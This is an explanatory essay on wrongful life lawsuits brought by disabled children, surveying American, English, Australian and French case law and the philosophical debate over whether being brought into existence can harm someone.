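# Wrongful life: can someone be harmed by being brought into existence?

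## What is a wrongful life claim, and why did American courts find it hard?

A wrongful life claim is a lawsuit by or for a child, usually one with a serious disability, who says that another person's fault caused the child to exist. The defendant is typically a doctor, hospital or laboratory that gave the parents wrong information, or no information, about a risk, so they went ahead with a conception or pregnancy they would otherwise have avoided. The child's complaint is about being born, not that the defendant caused the disability. To take that complaint seriously, a court seems to have to decide whether a person would have been better off never existing, and most American courts have declined to do so.

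*Child v. Parent* (Dinsdale, 1982) describes Shauna Curlender's case as the first wrongful life action to succeed on appeal. In January 1977, her parents had blood tests to find out whether they carried the gene for Tay-Sachs, a fatal inherited disease of the nervous system that a child is likely to have only if both parents are carriers. According to the complaint, the laboratories carelessly gave them inaccurate results. Shauna had Tay-Sachs. *Curlender v. Bio-Science Laboratories* (1980), the California Court of Appeal's decision, lists blindness, convulsions and an inability to sit up among the effects of her disease, and gives her life expectancy as four years. She sued through her father for the costs of her care, emotional distress, $3 million in punitive damages and the loss of "72.6 years of her life."

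The claim for those 72.6 years shows why courts found wrongful life cases hard. Shauna had the disease from conception, so no test result could have given her a life of normal length. If the results had been accurate, her parents would have had no child, or a different one.

### Who sues, and for what

The same laboratory error can lead to two lawsuits. In a wrongful birth claim, the parents sue for their own losses, such as the cost of medical care and their distress. In a wrongful life claim, the child sues. The Curlenders brought both, and the parents' case was still waiting for trial when the appeal court ruled on Shauna's. According to *The Impact of Post-Dobbs Abortion Bans on Prenatal Tort Claims*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, the child has a practical reason to sue too, because parents can recover costs only until the child comes of age, while the child can ask for a lifetime's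 expenses.

A prenatal injury claim also belongs to the child. Suppose careless treatment of a pregnant woman damages the hearing of her fetus. With proper treatment, the same child would have been born hearing, whereas the child in a wrongful life case could not have been born healthy. American courts once refused to compensate injuries that happened before birth, but they abandoned that rule long ago.

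Medical progress can move a case from one category to the other. In *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982), a case about inherited deafness, the Supreme Court of California noted that if doctors could treat such a condition in the womb, a child whose doctor had missed the diagnosis could say that she had lost a chance of being born hearing, or less severely deaf. Her claim would then resemble an ordinary claim for prenatal injury.

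### Faults before conception and faults during pregnancy

Some of these mistakes happen before the child is conceived. A laboratory misreads a carrier test, or a specialist fails to see that a couple's first child has an inherited condition. Others happen during pregnancy, when a doctor overlooks the mother's rubella (an infection that can damage the fetus) or never mentions amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus.

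The parents' options depend on when they learn of the risk. Each person develops from one particular egg and one particular sperm. A couple who learn of a risk before conception can wait, use a donor or decide not to have children. If they do have a child later, it will come from a different egg or sperm, so it will be as distinct from the one they would otherwise have had as a brother or sister. *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Adult Onset Conditions* (Tenenbaum, 2025) discusses clinics that carelessly select an embryo with a harmful mutation. The correct choice would have been another embryo, and so another child. Philosophers call the resulting moral puzzle the non-identity problem. Once a pregnancy has begun, the fetus already has its genes, and if no treatment exists, the parents can only continue the pregnancy or end it.

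In Shauna's case, the court could not tell which kind of mistake had been made because the complaint left out her date of birth. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported, in *Doctor Found Only 1% Liable in 'Wrongful Life' Award* (1985), that her mother had conceived after taking the test and being told she was not a carrier.

A mistake made before conception does not always lead to a wrongful life claim. In *Siemieniec v. Lutheran General Hospital*, a 1987 decision reprinted in Open Casebook's *Wrongful Birth, Wrongful Life, the Non-Identity Problem*, the Illinois Supreme Court described an earlier case in which a hospital gave a woman the wrong type of blood nine years before she conceived. The transfusion later injured her daughter. The court considered this a prenatal injury because, in its view, the daughter would have been born healthy if the hospital had used the right blood.

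### The ordinary rule of damages

Negligence is part of tort, the law of civil wrongs. Compensation in tort is meant to put the claimant, as nearly as money can, in the position he or she would have been in if the defendant had done nothing wrong. A court therefore compares that position with the claimant's actual one, and the award makes up the difference. If a careless driver breaks a cyclist's arm, the court compares the cyclist's condition with what it would have been had the arm not been broken. Pain is hard to price, but jurors know roughly what the cyclist has lost.

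This rule is hard to apply to Shauna. Her actual condition is easy enough to describe, but the court must compare it with the condition she would have been in if the laboratory had done its work properly. Her parents would then have learned that they were both carriers, and they would either not have conceived or, after further tests, have ended the pregnancy. Either way, Shauna would not have been born, so she would have had no condition to compare. The court cannot use the life of a healthy child instead, because that child would have been someone else. It could perhaps treat nonexistence as a kind of zero and ask whether her life falls below it, but philosophers dispute whether anyone can make such a comparison.

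### Why courts said no

The phrase "wrongful life" entered the law through a case that did not involve disability. In *Zepeda v. Zepeda* (1963), decided by the Illinois Appellate Court, an infant boy sued his father for causing him to be born outside marriage. The judges recognized that allowing the claim would create a new tort, warned that its social impact "could be staggering," and refused. They worried mostly about how many people might sue over the circumstances of their birth. Later courts extended the refusal to children with severe illnesses, even though their complaints were much more serious.

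The classic refusal to allow a wrongful life claim came from New Jersey's Supreme Court in *Gleitman v. Cosgrove* (1967). Mrs. Gleitman caught rubella early in pregnancy, and her doctor assured her that it would not affect the child. Her son Jeffrey was born with serious disabilities of sight, hearing and speech. To measure damages, the majority would have had to weigh Jeffrey's life against "the utter void of nonexistence," which it found impossible. It also relied on public policy, before *Roe v. Wade* (1973) established a constitutional right to abortion, and rejected the parents' claims as well as the child's. Justice Weintraub, writing separately, thought that a court that accepted such a claim would enter territory where "no one can find his way." The dissent objected that the majority left a serious wrong without a remedy and did nothing to discourage careless doctors.

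Twelve years later, in *Berman v. Allan* (1979), the Supreme Court of New Jersey changed its reasoning. Doctors had not suggested amniocentesis to a woman in her late thirties, and her daughter Sharon was born with Down syndrome. The majority now thought that some remedy might be possible if measuring damages were the only obstacle. But it held that Sharon had suffered no injury, because society believes that life, with or without a major disability, "is more precious than non-life." Sharon, the court said, would love and be loved. Her parents could recover for their emotional distress, but not for the cost of supporting her for life.

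*Gleitman* and *Berman* reach the same result for the child, and later courts often cite both grounds together, but the two are hard to reconcile. If nobody can compare a life with nonexistence, nobody can know that life is always better. New York's highest court relied on both in *Becker v. Schwartz* (1978), where it left the comparison to philosophers and theologians and then appealed to the high value that law and humanity place on life. *Berman*'s ground was also less convincing in the worst cases. The court's claim about Sharon's capacity for happiness was plausible for a child with Down syndrome, but it is much harder to make about a child with Tay-Sachs disease.

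Courts that rejected the child's claim often allowed the parents to sue over the same mistake. According to Tenenbaum, many courts define the parents' injury as a lost choice, to avoid calling the child an injury, and many award only the extra costs that come with the disability. As a result, a family's compensation could depend on whether the parents were alive and able to sue.

### *Curlender*: the child exists and suffers

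The California Court of Appeal tried to avoid the comparison. It wrote that a child like Shauna "both exists and suffers, due to the negligence of others," and that judges did not need to "retreat into meditation on the mysteries of life." The court held that, on the facts alleged, the laboratories had breached a duty of care they owed to the parents and to their future children, and that the injury was Shauna's birth with the disease. It agreed with *Zepeda* that birth outside marriage was not an injury, but it treated severe illness differently.

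The court then based damages on the life Shauna actually had, rejecting her claim for 72.6 lost years. She could seek compensation for her pain and suffering over the roughly four years she was expected to live, and for the special costs of her condition if her parents did not also recover them. She could also seek punitive damages, based on the allegation that a leading expert had warned the laboratories about their procedures.

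This was humane, but it left a gap in the reasoning. By refusing to compensate Shauna for the lost years, the court accepted that she could never have been healthy. Yet an award for pain also compensates for the difference between two conditions, and the court never said what it was comparing her pain with. It only denied that it was evaluating any "right not to be born."

The opinion also discussed parents' liability, which no party had raised. If doctors had properly warned the parents and they knowingly went ahead with the pregnancy, the court saw no good reason to protect the parents from answering for "the pain, suffering and misery which they have wrought upon their offspring." California's legislature responded quickly with Section 43.6 of the Civil Code, in force from January 1, 1982, which bars any suit against a parent on the ground that the child should not have been conceived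 or born. It also stops other defendants from using the parents' decision as a defense or as a reason to pay less in damages.

Shauna's own claim never produced a verdict. The laboratory settled in 1981 and paid her parents $1.6 million. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that she died before her sixth birthday. In 1985 a jury assigned 99 percent of the blame to the laboratory and 1 percent to the family's doctor, who had to contribute $9,840.

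### *Turpin*: the costs but not the suffering

The state's highest court took up the question in Joy Turpin's case. In September 1976 a hearing specialist tested Joy's older sister, Hope, and found her hearing normal, but Hope was completely deaf from an inherited condition. Their parents conceived Joy that December, and she was born with the same deafness. Joy asked for general damages, which compensate for pain, suffering and similar losses, and special damages, which cover measurable costs. Her costs were for teaching, training and hearing equipment.

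The court rejected *Berman*'s idea that life is always preferable as a matter of law. California already allowed adults with a terminal condition to refuse life-sustaining treatment, which showed that state policy did not always favor more life over less. The judges also did not see how awarding a child damages could imply contempt for the child's life. But they rejected *Curlender* too, for ignoring the fact that Joy would not have been born if the defendants had done their work carefully. On general damages, they reasoned much as the *Gleitman* court had, that a jury could not rationally determine whether Joy was worse off than if she had never been born, and that even if it could, putting a figure on the difference lay "outside the realm of human competence."

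The court allowed special damages under the benefit doctrine, by which a court sets the benefit of a wrongful act off against the harm when both affect the same interest. Joy's claim for suffering concerned her general well-being, and the defendants' mistake had also given her existence, with its capacity for love and pleasure, so nobody could calculate the offset. Her claim for expenses concerned her finances, where the mistake had brought extra costs and no benefit. The court added that a child's medical care should not depend on whether the parents are available to sue. Since Joy and her parents could not both recover the same expenses, her own claim in practice covered the years after she came of age.

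Justice Mosk, joined by Chief Justice Bird, dissented. He called it "internally inconsistent" to allow special damages but refuse all general damages "for the very same tort," and he would have upheld *Curlender* in full.

Logically, Mosk had a point. If a court cannot tell whether Joy suffered any injury by being born, it is odd for it to order payment of the bills that follow from that injury. The majority even thought it "quite unlikely" that a jury would ever find life with deafness worse than no life. The original problem also applies to money as much as to pain, because without the mistake Joy would not have existed to be spared the expense. The benefit doctrine cannot establish that she was harmed, because it only explains how to reduce an award once there is a harm. In *Siemieniec* the Illinois Supreme Court repeated *Turpin*'s criticism of *Curlender* almost word for word to deny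 a boy with hemophilia even the costs of his treatment as an adult. Mosk's own solution was no better, since, like *Curlender*, it did not address how life with a disability compares with no life. *Turpin* is easier to defend as a practical compromise, because someone has to pay the bills and it is better that a careless professional does so than the child.

### Where American states stand now

New Jersey changed course again in *Procanik v. Cillo* (1984) and adopted the same kind of compromise, as Washington had in *Harbeson v. Parke-Davis* (1983). Few other states followed. The *State Survey of Prenatal Tort Claims* (2024), a table that accompanies the *Michigan Law Review* note and is current to March 2023, shows the following.

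| Position on wrongful life claims | States |
|---|---|
| Allowed | California, New Jersey, Rhode Island, Washington |
| Barred by statute | 15, among them Michigan, Minnesota, Pennsylvania and Utah |
| Barred by court decision | 22, among them Florida, Illinois, New York and Texas |
| No entry | 9, and the District of Columbia |

The statutes in Arizona, Arkansas, Iowa and Michigan make an exception for gross negligence. Rhode Island's place on the list is weak because it depends on one 2016 trial court ruling. Sources also disagree about a few states. LegalMatch's *Wrongful Life Lawsuits* counts Maine among the states that allow the claim and leaves out Rhode Island, while the survey lists Maine's statute as a bar. *The Death of Wrongful Life*, a commentary from the American Council on Science and Health, counts 38 refusals where the survey has 37. West Virginia may account for the difference,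 because the survey has no entry for it but *Siemieniec* lists a 1985 West Virginia decision among the refusals. Even so, Tenenbaum wrote in 2025 that "the vast majority of courts" reject these claims, citing decisions from California, New Jersey and Washington as the exceptions.

Washington's Supreme Court has since questioned the distinction between wrongful life and wrongful birth. In *Pacheco v. United States* (2022), a clinic gave a woman a flu shot instead of her contraceptive injection, and she gave birth to a daughter with a serious brain condition. ACSH reports that the court declined to put the case in either category and treated it as negligent reproductive health care, which supported an award of more than ten million dollars.

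The larger threat to these claims now comes from abortion law. Many depend on the argument that the mother would have ended the pregnancy, and New Jersey's Supreme Court held in 1992 that no child born before *Roe v. Wade* could bring one. The United States Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), and the *Michigan Law Review* note predicts that the bans that followed will make it harder for families to prove that a doctor's silence made a difference. A claim like Joy Turpin's should be less affected, since her parents said they would never have conceived her.

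## How have English and French law answered the claim?

In England, the outcome often depends on whether the mistake came before conception or during pregnancy. Under a 1976 statute, a child can sometimes sue over bad advice given before conception but not over a missed diagnosis in pregnancy. In 2000, France's highest civil court allowed a child's claim over a missed diagnosis, but parliament abolished such claims within sixteen months.

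### *McKay* and the mislaid blood tests

Mary McKay's mother caught rubella during pregnancy. The defendants carelessly mislaid her blood tests and samples, and she was wrongly told that she was not infected, so she never considered an abortion. Mary was born in 1975 with disabilities that included partial blindness and deafness. In *McKay v Essex Area Health Authority* (1982), the Court of Appeal struck out her wrongful life claim, meaning that it would have failed even if she had proved every fact she alleged. Purshouse (2025), in *Reconceiving Tort Liability for “Wrongful Life”*, notes that Mary also made an ordinary prenatal injury claim, which was that nobody had given an injection that might have limited the damage in the womb. The appeal did not concern that claim.

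Lord Justice Stephenson reasoned that the only duty anyone could owe to a fetus already infected was to end its life or give the mother the chance to do so. He thought such a duty would offend the sanctity of life and treat a disabled child's life as "so much less valuable that it was not worth preserving." Lord Justice Griffiths relied most on the difficulty of assessing damages. Rubella had caused Mary's disabilities and the defendants had caused only her birth, so a court would have to put a value on her not existing, which he considered impossible.

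The argument about a duty to kill is the weakest of these. Mary's mother needed an accurate test result, and she would then have decided about the pregnancy herself. Griffiths himself described a doctor's duty in those terms. The objection about damages is harder to answer. It defeated Jeffrey Gleitman's claim in New Jersey, and Purshouse still considers it the most formidable.

### What the 1976 Act allows

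Mary was born too early for the Congenital Disabilities (Civil Liability) Act 1976, which covers births after 22 July of that year. Parliament passed it after thalidomide, a drug sold as a safe cure for morning sickness, caused widespread birth defects. Under the Act, a child can sue if an "occurrence" before birth led to the child's disability and the defendant breached a duty to one of the parents.

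Section 1(2)(b), which covers pregnancy and birth, requires that the occurrence left the child with disabilities "which would not otherwise have been present." Mary could not have met that condition, because without the mistake she would not have been born. Section 1(2)(a), which covers events before conception, has no such condition. It requires only that the occurrence affected a parent's "ability to have a normal, healthy child", even if that healthy child would have been somebody else.

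The Law Commission, which drafted the text, intended this difference. The High Court's *Toombes v Mitchell* (2020) recounts the Commission's reasoning. One of its examples was a child disabled by syphilis because a man had hidden his infection from the mother. The Commission thought that child should have a remedy and denied that the case was one of wrongful life. It proposed to measure damages by comparing the child with the same child free of the disability. Where the mother was already pregnant, however, it feared that the threat of lawsuits would push doctors to advise abortions in doubtful cases.

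The proposed comparison is a fiction, because the child in the syphilis example could not have come into existence through any other act of intercourse. Parliament repeated the fiction in 1990, when it added section 1A on fertility treatment. That section lets a disabled child sue over a clinic's careless choice of embryo, although the right choice would have produced a different child. According to Purshouse, the legal scholar Rosamund Scott found that members of Parliament treated this as a form of prenatal injury in the debates. Parliament therefore seems to have created a wrongful life claim by accident.

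### Evie Toombes and the folic acid

In February 2001, Evie Toombes's mother went to her family doctor, Philip Mitchell, to discuss having a baby. Doctors at the time routinely advised women to take folic acid before conceiving and during the first months of pregnancy, because it may reduce the risk of spina bifida and related defects of the spine. The two sides provisionally agreed that Mitchell had called folic acid optional and had not mentioned spina bifida, so that the court could first decide whether the law allowed Evie's claim. Evie was conceived soon afterwards and born that November with a spinal defect that severely limits her mobility.

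With proper advice, Evie's mother would have waited some weeks for the folic acid to build up. The parties agreed that she would then have conceived "a genetically different person" without the defect, so Evie was arguing that a brother or sister should have been born in her place.

Mitchell's lawyer objected that there had been no "occurrence", because the mother's body was the same after the appointment as before it. Mrs Justice Lambert replied that the occurrence was intercourse while the mother lacked folic acid. The lawyer also argued that Evie could never have been born without her disability. The judge accepted this but held that it did not matter, because Parliament had deliberately left the condition about pregnancy out of section 1(2)(a). She saw no difficulty over damages, since the Act treats the child's disabilities as the damage and a court can assess them as it would any personal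 injury.

Evie, a para rider who campaigns on hidden disabilities and has written a book, won at trial in 2021. Her claim did not require anyone to say that she would have been better off unborn, because Parliament had instructed courts, through the Act, to decide such claims without answering that question. *Toombes* is therefore good authority on what Parliament enacted, but it is not evidence that Evie was worse off than if she had never existed.

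Lambert's one limit was that a child has no claim if a doctor carelessly reassures a couple about their genes and the child then inherits a disability. She reasoned that the couple could not have conceived a healthy child in any circumstances. This limit would probably exclude the claims of Shauna Curlender and Joy Turpin, the children in the two Californian cases. But her reasoning does not fit a disease like Tay-Sachs, because each child of two carriers has a three in four chance of not having the disease.

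For families, the decision matters most over the long term. In *“Wrongful Life” Revisited* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021), the barrister Robert Kellar points out that a mother's own claim covers costs only for her expected lifetime, while the child's claim covers them for the child's expected lifetime. Evie's mother had not wanted to sue on her own behalf.

### Is the dividing line arbitrary?

Purshouse argues that no principled reason explains why Evie should win and Mary should lose, since neither would have existed without the mistake. The only explanation he finds for the difference is the Law Commission's fear about abortion, and he rejects it. Doctors satisfy their duty by giving accurate information. English law already lets parents sue over the same missed diagnoses, so any pressure on doctors already exists. Abortion is also lawful in England under statutory conditions, one of which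 concerns serious disability in the fetus.

He adds that courts elsewhere, without such a statute, do not make this distinction. In Ontario, premature triplets sued because their mother had taken a fertility drug that made a multiple pregnancy more likely. In Manitoba, children sued over an epilepsy drug that their mother was taking when she conceived. Both courts called these wrongful life claims and rejected them, but the claims would probably succeed in England.

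Purshouse's criticism holds even if ending a pregnancy is morally much graver than delaying conception. That moral difference may give a reason for the distinction, but it concerns what parents and doctors may do and does not explain why one child has suffered damage and the other has not.

He thinks the courts' traditional refusal of wrongful life claims is justified, which may disappoint people who sympathize with Mary. He wanted Parliament to mark the Act's fiftieth anniversary, in 2026, by repealing it or reforming it "root and branch". He considers two ways of making the law consistent, and thinks either would improve on the Act. One would allow a claim only where the bad in a life outweighs the good, but this would exclude Evie. The other would treat a disability as damage even if the child could not have lived without it, but this might let in claims for very minor conditions. He also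 imagines an "Eddie Toombes" who has disabilities but no careless doctor to sue. Tort law would give Eddie nothing, though his needs could be just as great as Evie's.

### Does the claim demean disabled people?

The High Court of Australia gave the fullest judicial argument on this point in *Harriton v Stephens* (2006). Alexia Harriton's mother had a fever and a rash early in pregnancy, and her doctor assured her that she did not have rubella. Alexia was born blind and deaf, with intellectual and physical disabilities that require constant care. The court rejected her claim, with only Justice Kirby dissenting.

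Justice Crennan, who wrote the main judgment, held that nobody could prove a loss by comparison with nonexistence. She also called it "odious and repugnant" to suggest that a disabled person would have been better off not being born. She wrote that Alexia's disabilities were "only one dimension of her humanity", that her parents were devoted to her, and that nobody had argued that she could not feel pleasure. Crennan thought the claim conflicted with the laws against disability discrimination and with the criminal law, under which a killer cannot plead that the victim would have been better off unborn.

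Kirby replied that Alexia was complaining of her suffering, and that her complaint implied nothing about how others should treat her. Nobody thinks compensating a baby injured in the womb insults the baby. He argued that money would give her "practical empowerment" and a more dignified life, while refusing it would leave her care to her family, charity or the state.

This argument is persuasive about the effect of an award, but less so about what she would have to prove. Kirby himself accepted that the ordinary rule of damages, strictly applied, required her to show that nonexistence would have been preferable. If a court insists on that proof, her lawyers must argue what Crennan found repugnant. The English Act avoids the insult because a claimant like Evie never has to compare her life with nonexistence.

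Supporters of these claims also cite cases in which judges have let doctors withdraw treatment that was keeping a severely ill newborn alive. Kirby took these cases as proof that courts already compare existence with nonexistence. Crennan answered that the judges in such cases choose between two courses of treatment, based on medical evidence and the child's best interests, and do not have to find that anyone has suffered damage.

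Purshouse concedes more than Crennan does. He agrees that the treatment cases support the idea that existence can be harmful from a child's point of view, but he doubts whether judges would limit wrongful life claims to equally extreme cases. Judges have strong reason to be strict when a ruling will lead to a child's death. When a ruling will pay for a child's care, sympathy encourages leniency, and courts might gradually declare that more and more conditions make life worse than nonexistence, including conditions with which many people live happily. He admits that this is speculative. The argument supports caution about where courts draw the line, but it doesn't count against claims in the worst cases. In those cases, he argues separately that a child overwhelmed by suffering may get little benefit from money.

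### *Perruche*: a French court says yes

Nicolas Perruche's mother had decided to end her pregnancy if she had rubella. Errors by her doctor and a laboratory led her to believe she was immune, and Nicolas was born with severe disabilities caused by the infection. French courts agreed that his parents should receive compensation, but disagreed for years about whether Nicolas himself should.

The appeal court in Orléans rejected his claim in 1999. It reasoned that rubella had caused his disabilities and that no treatment could have prevented or reduced them. In the court's view, the only consequence of the errors was his birth, and nobody has a right to be born or not to be born. On 17 November 2000 the Cour de cassation (2000), France's highest court for civil cases, overturned that judgment in a full sitting. It reasoned in a single sentence that, because the errors had prevented the mother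 from choosing an abortion to avoid the birth of a disabled child, the child could claim compensation for the harm resulting from the disability and caused by the errors.

The causal chain runs from the error to the mother's lost choice, and from there to a disabled child. The last step is weak because the error explains why the child was born, but the child would have had the disability whatever the doctor said. Like the Californian court in *Curlender*, the judges awarded compensation for the disability without saying what they were comparing it with.

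On 13 July 2001 the court kept the principle in three rulings but rejected the children's claims, because the legal conditions for a medical abortion had not been met. On 28 November 2001 it ruled in favor of Lionel, a boy with Down syndrome whose mother's doctor had not passed on alarming test results. Jerry Sainte-Rose, the advocate general who had argued against the claim in *Perruche*, complained that courts would now have to ask medical experts whether a living child could lawfully have been aborted.

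### The protests

*Rapport d'information sur la jurisprudence « Perruche »* (Garrec, 2002) records a French Senate hearing on the rulings. Xavier Mirabel, a cancer doctor who spoke as the father of a girl with Down syndrome, said that without the medical error the child would have had the same disability and been dead, so the consequence of the error was life. He was also angry at the local health insurance fund, which had argued in *Perruche* that Nicolas's birth had caused it a loss because it had to pay for his care.

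Other speakers were less hostile to the parents who sued. Marie-Sophie Desaulle, president of an association for people with paralysis, understood why they did so. An adult who could never work received 3,700 francs a month, half the minimum wage. Desaulle wanted support for everyone with a disability, whether or not a doctor had made a mistake. Patrick Gohet, of a federation of families of people with intellectual disabilities, warned that the rulings would divide disabled people into those who could claim and those who could not.

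The national ethics committee feared that a right not to be born would put eugenic pressure on parents and doctors. Insurers were raising doctors' premiums, and in the winter of 2001–2002 many ultrasound specialists refused to do prenatal scans in protest.

### The law of 4 March 2002

Parliament responded in Article 1 of a law on patients' rights, which begins by providing that nobody can claim to have been harmed by the mere fact of being born. Its main effects are these:

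- A child can still sue if a medical fault directly caused the disability, made it worse or prevented steps that would have reduced it.
- If a serious and clear fault meant that nobody detected the disability during pregnancy, the parents can claim for their own loss. They cannot claim the special costs of the disability over the child's life.
- Those costs fall to "national solidarity", meaning public support.

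The law therefore did more than reverse *Perruche*. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, which hears claims against public hospitals, had always refused to treat the disability as harm to the child. But in a 1997 case it had awarded the parents 5,000 francs a month for as long as their son lived. The new law also ended awards of this kind, which parents could previously have claimed in their own names. The promised support came slowly, and it took a further law in 2005 to create a new allowance for the costs of disability.

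Parliament also applied the new rules to lawsuits already under way. In *Draon v. France* and *Maurice v. France* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that this violated the property rights of parents who had a legitimate expectation of compensation. In June 2010 the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French statutes against the constitution, upheld the ban on the child's claim and the limits on the parents', but struck down their application to pending cases. French courts then disagreed about whether the new rules applied when a child was born before the law but the parents sued after it. In *N.M. and Others v. France* (2022), the European Court again ruled for the parents. None of these rulings restored the child's claim for those born after the law.

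### Gosseries on why the disability is not damage

The Belgian philosopher Axel Gosseries thinks the French judges went wrong about damage more than about causation. His paper *Faut-il couper les ailes à l'arrêt "Perruche"?*, based on a talk from March 2002, starts from the ordinary rule that damage means being worse off than one would otherwise have been. If Lionel's parents would have continued the pregnancy anyway, the doctor's silence made no difference to him. If they would have ended it, he would not exist, and nonexistence is not a condition that a person can be in. Gosseries's objection is that one of the two things to be compared is missing, not that its value is hard to measure.

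He allows one exception, for a life that falls irreversibly below a minimum of dignity, for instance because it consists of terrible suffering, as he thinks a life with Tay-Sachs might. The court can then compare the child's condition with that minimum, without considering nonexistence. He rejects "normality" as the standard because it would count a person with a happy and fulfilled life as damaged merely for falling short of other people's expectations. Neither Nicolas's parents nor Lionel's had claimed that their son's life fell below the minimum.

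Gosseries is less convincing about remedies. He writes that only euthanasia could repair such extreme damage. But courts regularly award money for losses they cannot undo, such as a lost leg, and money could at least pay for pain relief and nursing.

His case for public support does not depend on any of this. He writes that relying on lawsuits to meet the needs of children like Nicolas is like compensating earthquake victims only for the mistakes of careless rescuers. He argues that support should depend on the child's needs, whatever caused the disability, and that the public fund that pays could recover money from doctors who were at fault. Purshouse's example of Eddie Toombes supports the same conclusion. The difficulty, as Desaulle told the senators, is that families went to court because public support was too low to live on.

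## Can a life be bad for someone when the alternative was never to exist?

The obvious way to explain how a life can be bad for the person living it is to say that they would have been better off never existing. The judges in *Gleitman* thought nobody could make that comparison, and Gosseries thought one of the two things to be compared was missing. Yet some lives are so full of suffering that it is hard to believe the child was not harmed by being created. In *Wrongful Life*, the American philosopher Jeff McMahan (1997) gives the example of a child with dystrophic epidermolysis bullosa, an inherited disease in which the skin blisters and comes away at slight contact. He considers this a clear case of a life not worth living, meaning one whose evils outweigh its goods for the person who lives it.

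### The argument from incomparability

The argument that creating such a child does no harm has three premises:

1. An act harms a person only if it leaves that person worse off than he or she would otherwise have been.
2. If nobody had created this child, the child would never have existed.
3. Never existing is not a condition, good or bad, that anyone is in.

The child is therefore not worse off than if he or she had never existed, so creating the child did no harm, however much the child suffers.

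The first premise is the comparative account of harm, which works well for the cyclist with the broken arm. The second describes every wrongful life case. The third has wide support. Różyńska (2014), in *Wolałbym nie istnieć niż żyć w takim stanie*, reports that the great majority of philosophers and bioethicists share the judges' view that nobody can sensibly compare existence with nonexistence. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, for example, held that a person has to exist to be better off, and that "better off never existing" is therefore a contradiction.

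Some philosophers reply by giving nonexistence a value of zero. McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, calls this "strained" because it treats someone who never exists like someone whose life contains equal amounts of good and bad. Another reply is that even if nothing can be better for a person who never exists, a person who does exist can say that never existing would have been better. McMahan (2012), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, rejects this too, because if existing is worse for her, never existing would have been better for her, but then she would not have existed for anything to be better for her.

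### Why judgments about death do not help

People often say that someone would be better off dead, although a dead person, like someone who never existed, is not in any condition. The ancient philosopher Epicurus concluded that death cannot be bad for the person who dies. Most people disagree, and they can do so without assigning a value to being dead, by comparing a longer life with a shorter one.

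Feinberg (1986), in *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming*, shows with an example how exact this comparison can be. A boy falls from a cliff toward certain death on the rocks. On the way down he touches a wire that an electric company carelessly left live, and it kills him instantly. The company has harmed him, but only by taking about one second of his life. Both the life he had and the slightly longer one he would have had are his.

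A judge deciding a case about a severely ill newborn compares a longer and a shorter life of the same child. In a wrongful life case there is only one life to consider, because never existing does not count as a very short life when nobody lives it. This difference supports Justice Crennan's answer to Justice Kirby about the newborn cases.

McMahan acknowledges that the distinction has an awkward result. Dying immediately after beginning to exist can be better or worse for someone, while never existing cannot, even though the two seem almost the same. He answers that human beings begin with little or no consciousness and no psychological ties to their later selves, so death at that point matters very little to them. This makes the difference between the two cases small but does not eliminate it.

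### Feinberg: would an advocate choose this life?

Feinberg agreed that nonexistence is not a condition that anyone is in, but he still wanted to keep a comparison, so he asked whether it would be rational to prefer nonexistence to the life in question. He thought this was sometimes easy to judge. In a New York case about a child born outside marriage, a judge had said it was impossible to choose between that life and no life at all. Feinberg replied that the life was clearly preferable.

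Babies cannot have a preference between existing and never existing. Steinbock and McClamrock (1994), in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, point out that it makes no sense to ask what a baby would want if it could speak, because it has never been able to understand the choice. Feinberg instead imagines a proxy who chooses on the child's behalf and cares only about the child's welfare. In his view, the child has been harmed if reason requires the proxy to choose nonexistence, but not if reason merely permits it. Feinberg thinks reason requires it when all the child's interests, present and future, are "doomed to defeat".

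The main objection is that hardly any life meets this standard. According to Steinbock and McClamrock, it covers only children who have chronic pain and cannot develop any interests that might make up for it. A child born into slavery, or one very likely to starve in the first years of life, would not qualify. They also cite the legal scholar John Robertson's example of a blind and deaf infant with profound intellectual disabilities, who will spend a few years in a crib in a state institution. This child has known nothing else, so nobody can be sure that the child would agree with adults who might think they would rather die than live like that.

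Even Tay-Sachs is not a simple case. Steinbock discussed it in her 1986 article *The Logical Case for "Wrongful Life"*, and Feinberg quotes her description of the disease. A child develops normally for six to eight months, is likely to be paralyzed and blind by eighteen months, and usually spends the last few years in a vegetative state. In the early months, the child's interests in food, warmth and company are not defeated. A strict reading of Feinberg's test might therefore exclude Shauna Curlender, while a test that weighed the good months against the bad years might not.

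The narrowness of the test does not prove it wrong, since perhaps creating a child very rarely harms the child. Różyńska thinks the test survives the problem of nonexistence, though she finds many difficulties in interpreting it. But it is unclear what makes the proxy's preference rational. The proxy cannot be comparing two conditions of the child, because Feinberg agrees that there is only one. The proxy must be judging the child's life to be bad, so the badness of the life explains the preference, and the comparison with nonexistence adds nothing to the explanation.

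### McMahan: bad, but not worse

According to McMahan, a life can be bad for the person who lives it because its evils outweigh its goods, even if it is not worse for that person than never existing. Creating someone with such a life is a noncomparative harm. Pain is the easiest illustration, since a person in agony can know that it is bad without thinking of an alternative.

Suppose we could add up the goods and evils of a whole life. Ruth's life contains 20 units of good and 80 of evil, while Clara's contains 80 of good and 20 of evil.

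| | Ruth | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of the life | −60 | +60 |
| Balance if never created | none | none |
| Comparative account | no harm | no benefit |
| Noncomparative account | harm | benefit |

On the comparative account, there is nothing to subtract from Ruth's −60, because she would have had no level of well-being if she had never existed. Having no level is different from having a level of zero, which is the balance of a life whose goods and evils are equal. On the noncomparative account, −60 is enough to show that her life is bad for her.

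McMahan thinks that harm has two forms, comparative and noncomparative, and that the noncomparative form matters mainly when an act brings a person into existence. He keeps the ordinary, comparative form because, he argues, if all harm were noncomparative, killing someone painlessly would not harm that person, since it puts the victim in no bad state.

The reason not to create Ruth is unusual because a couple who act on it spare nobody, even though ignoring it would result in a person for whom their act was bad. In his 2009 paper, McMahan concludes that the reason must be impersonal, meaning that it rests on the outcome being worse rather than on its being worse for Ruth.

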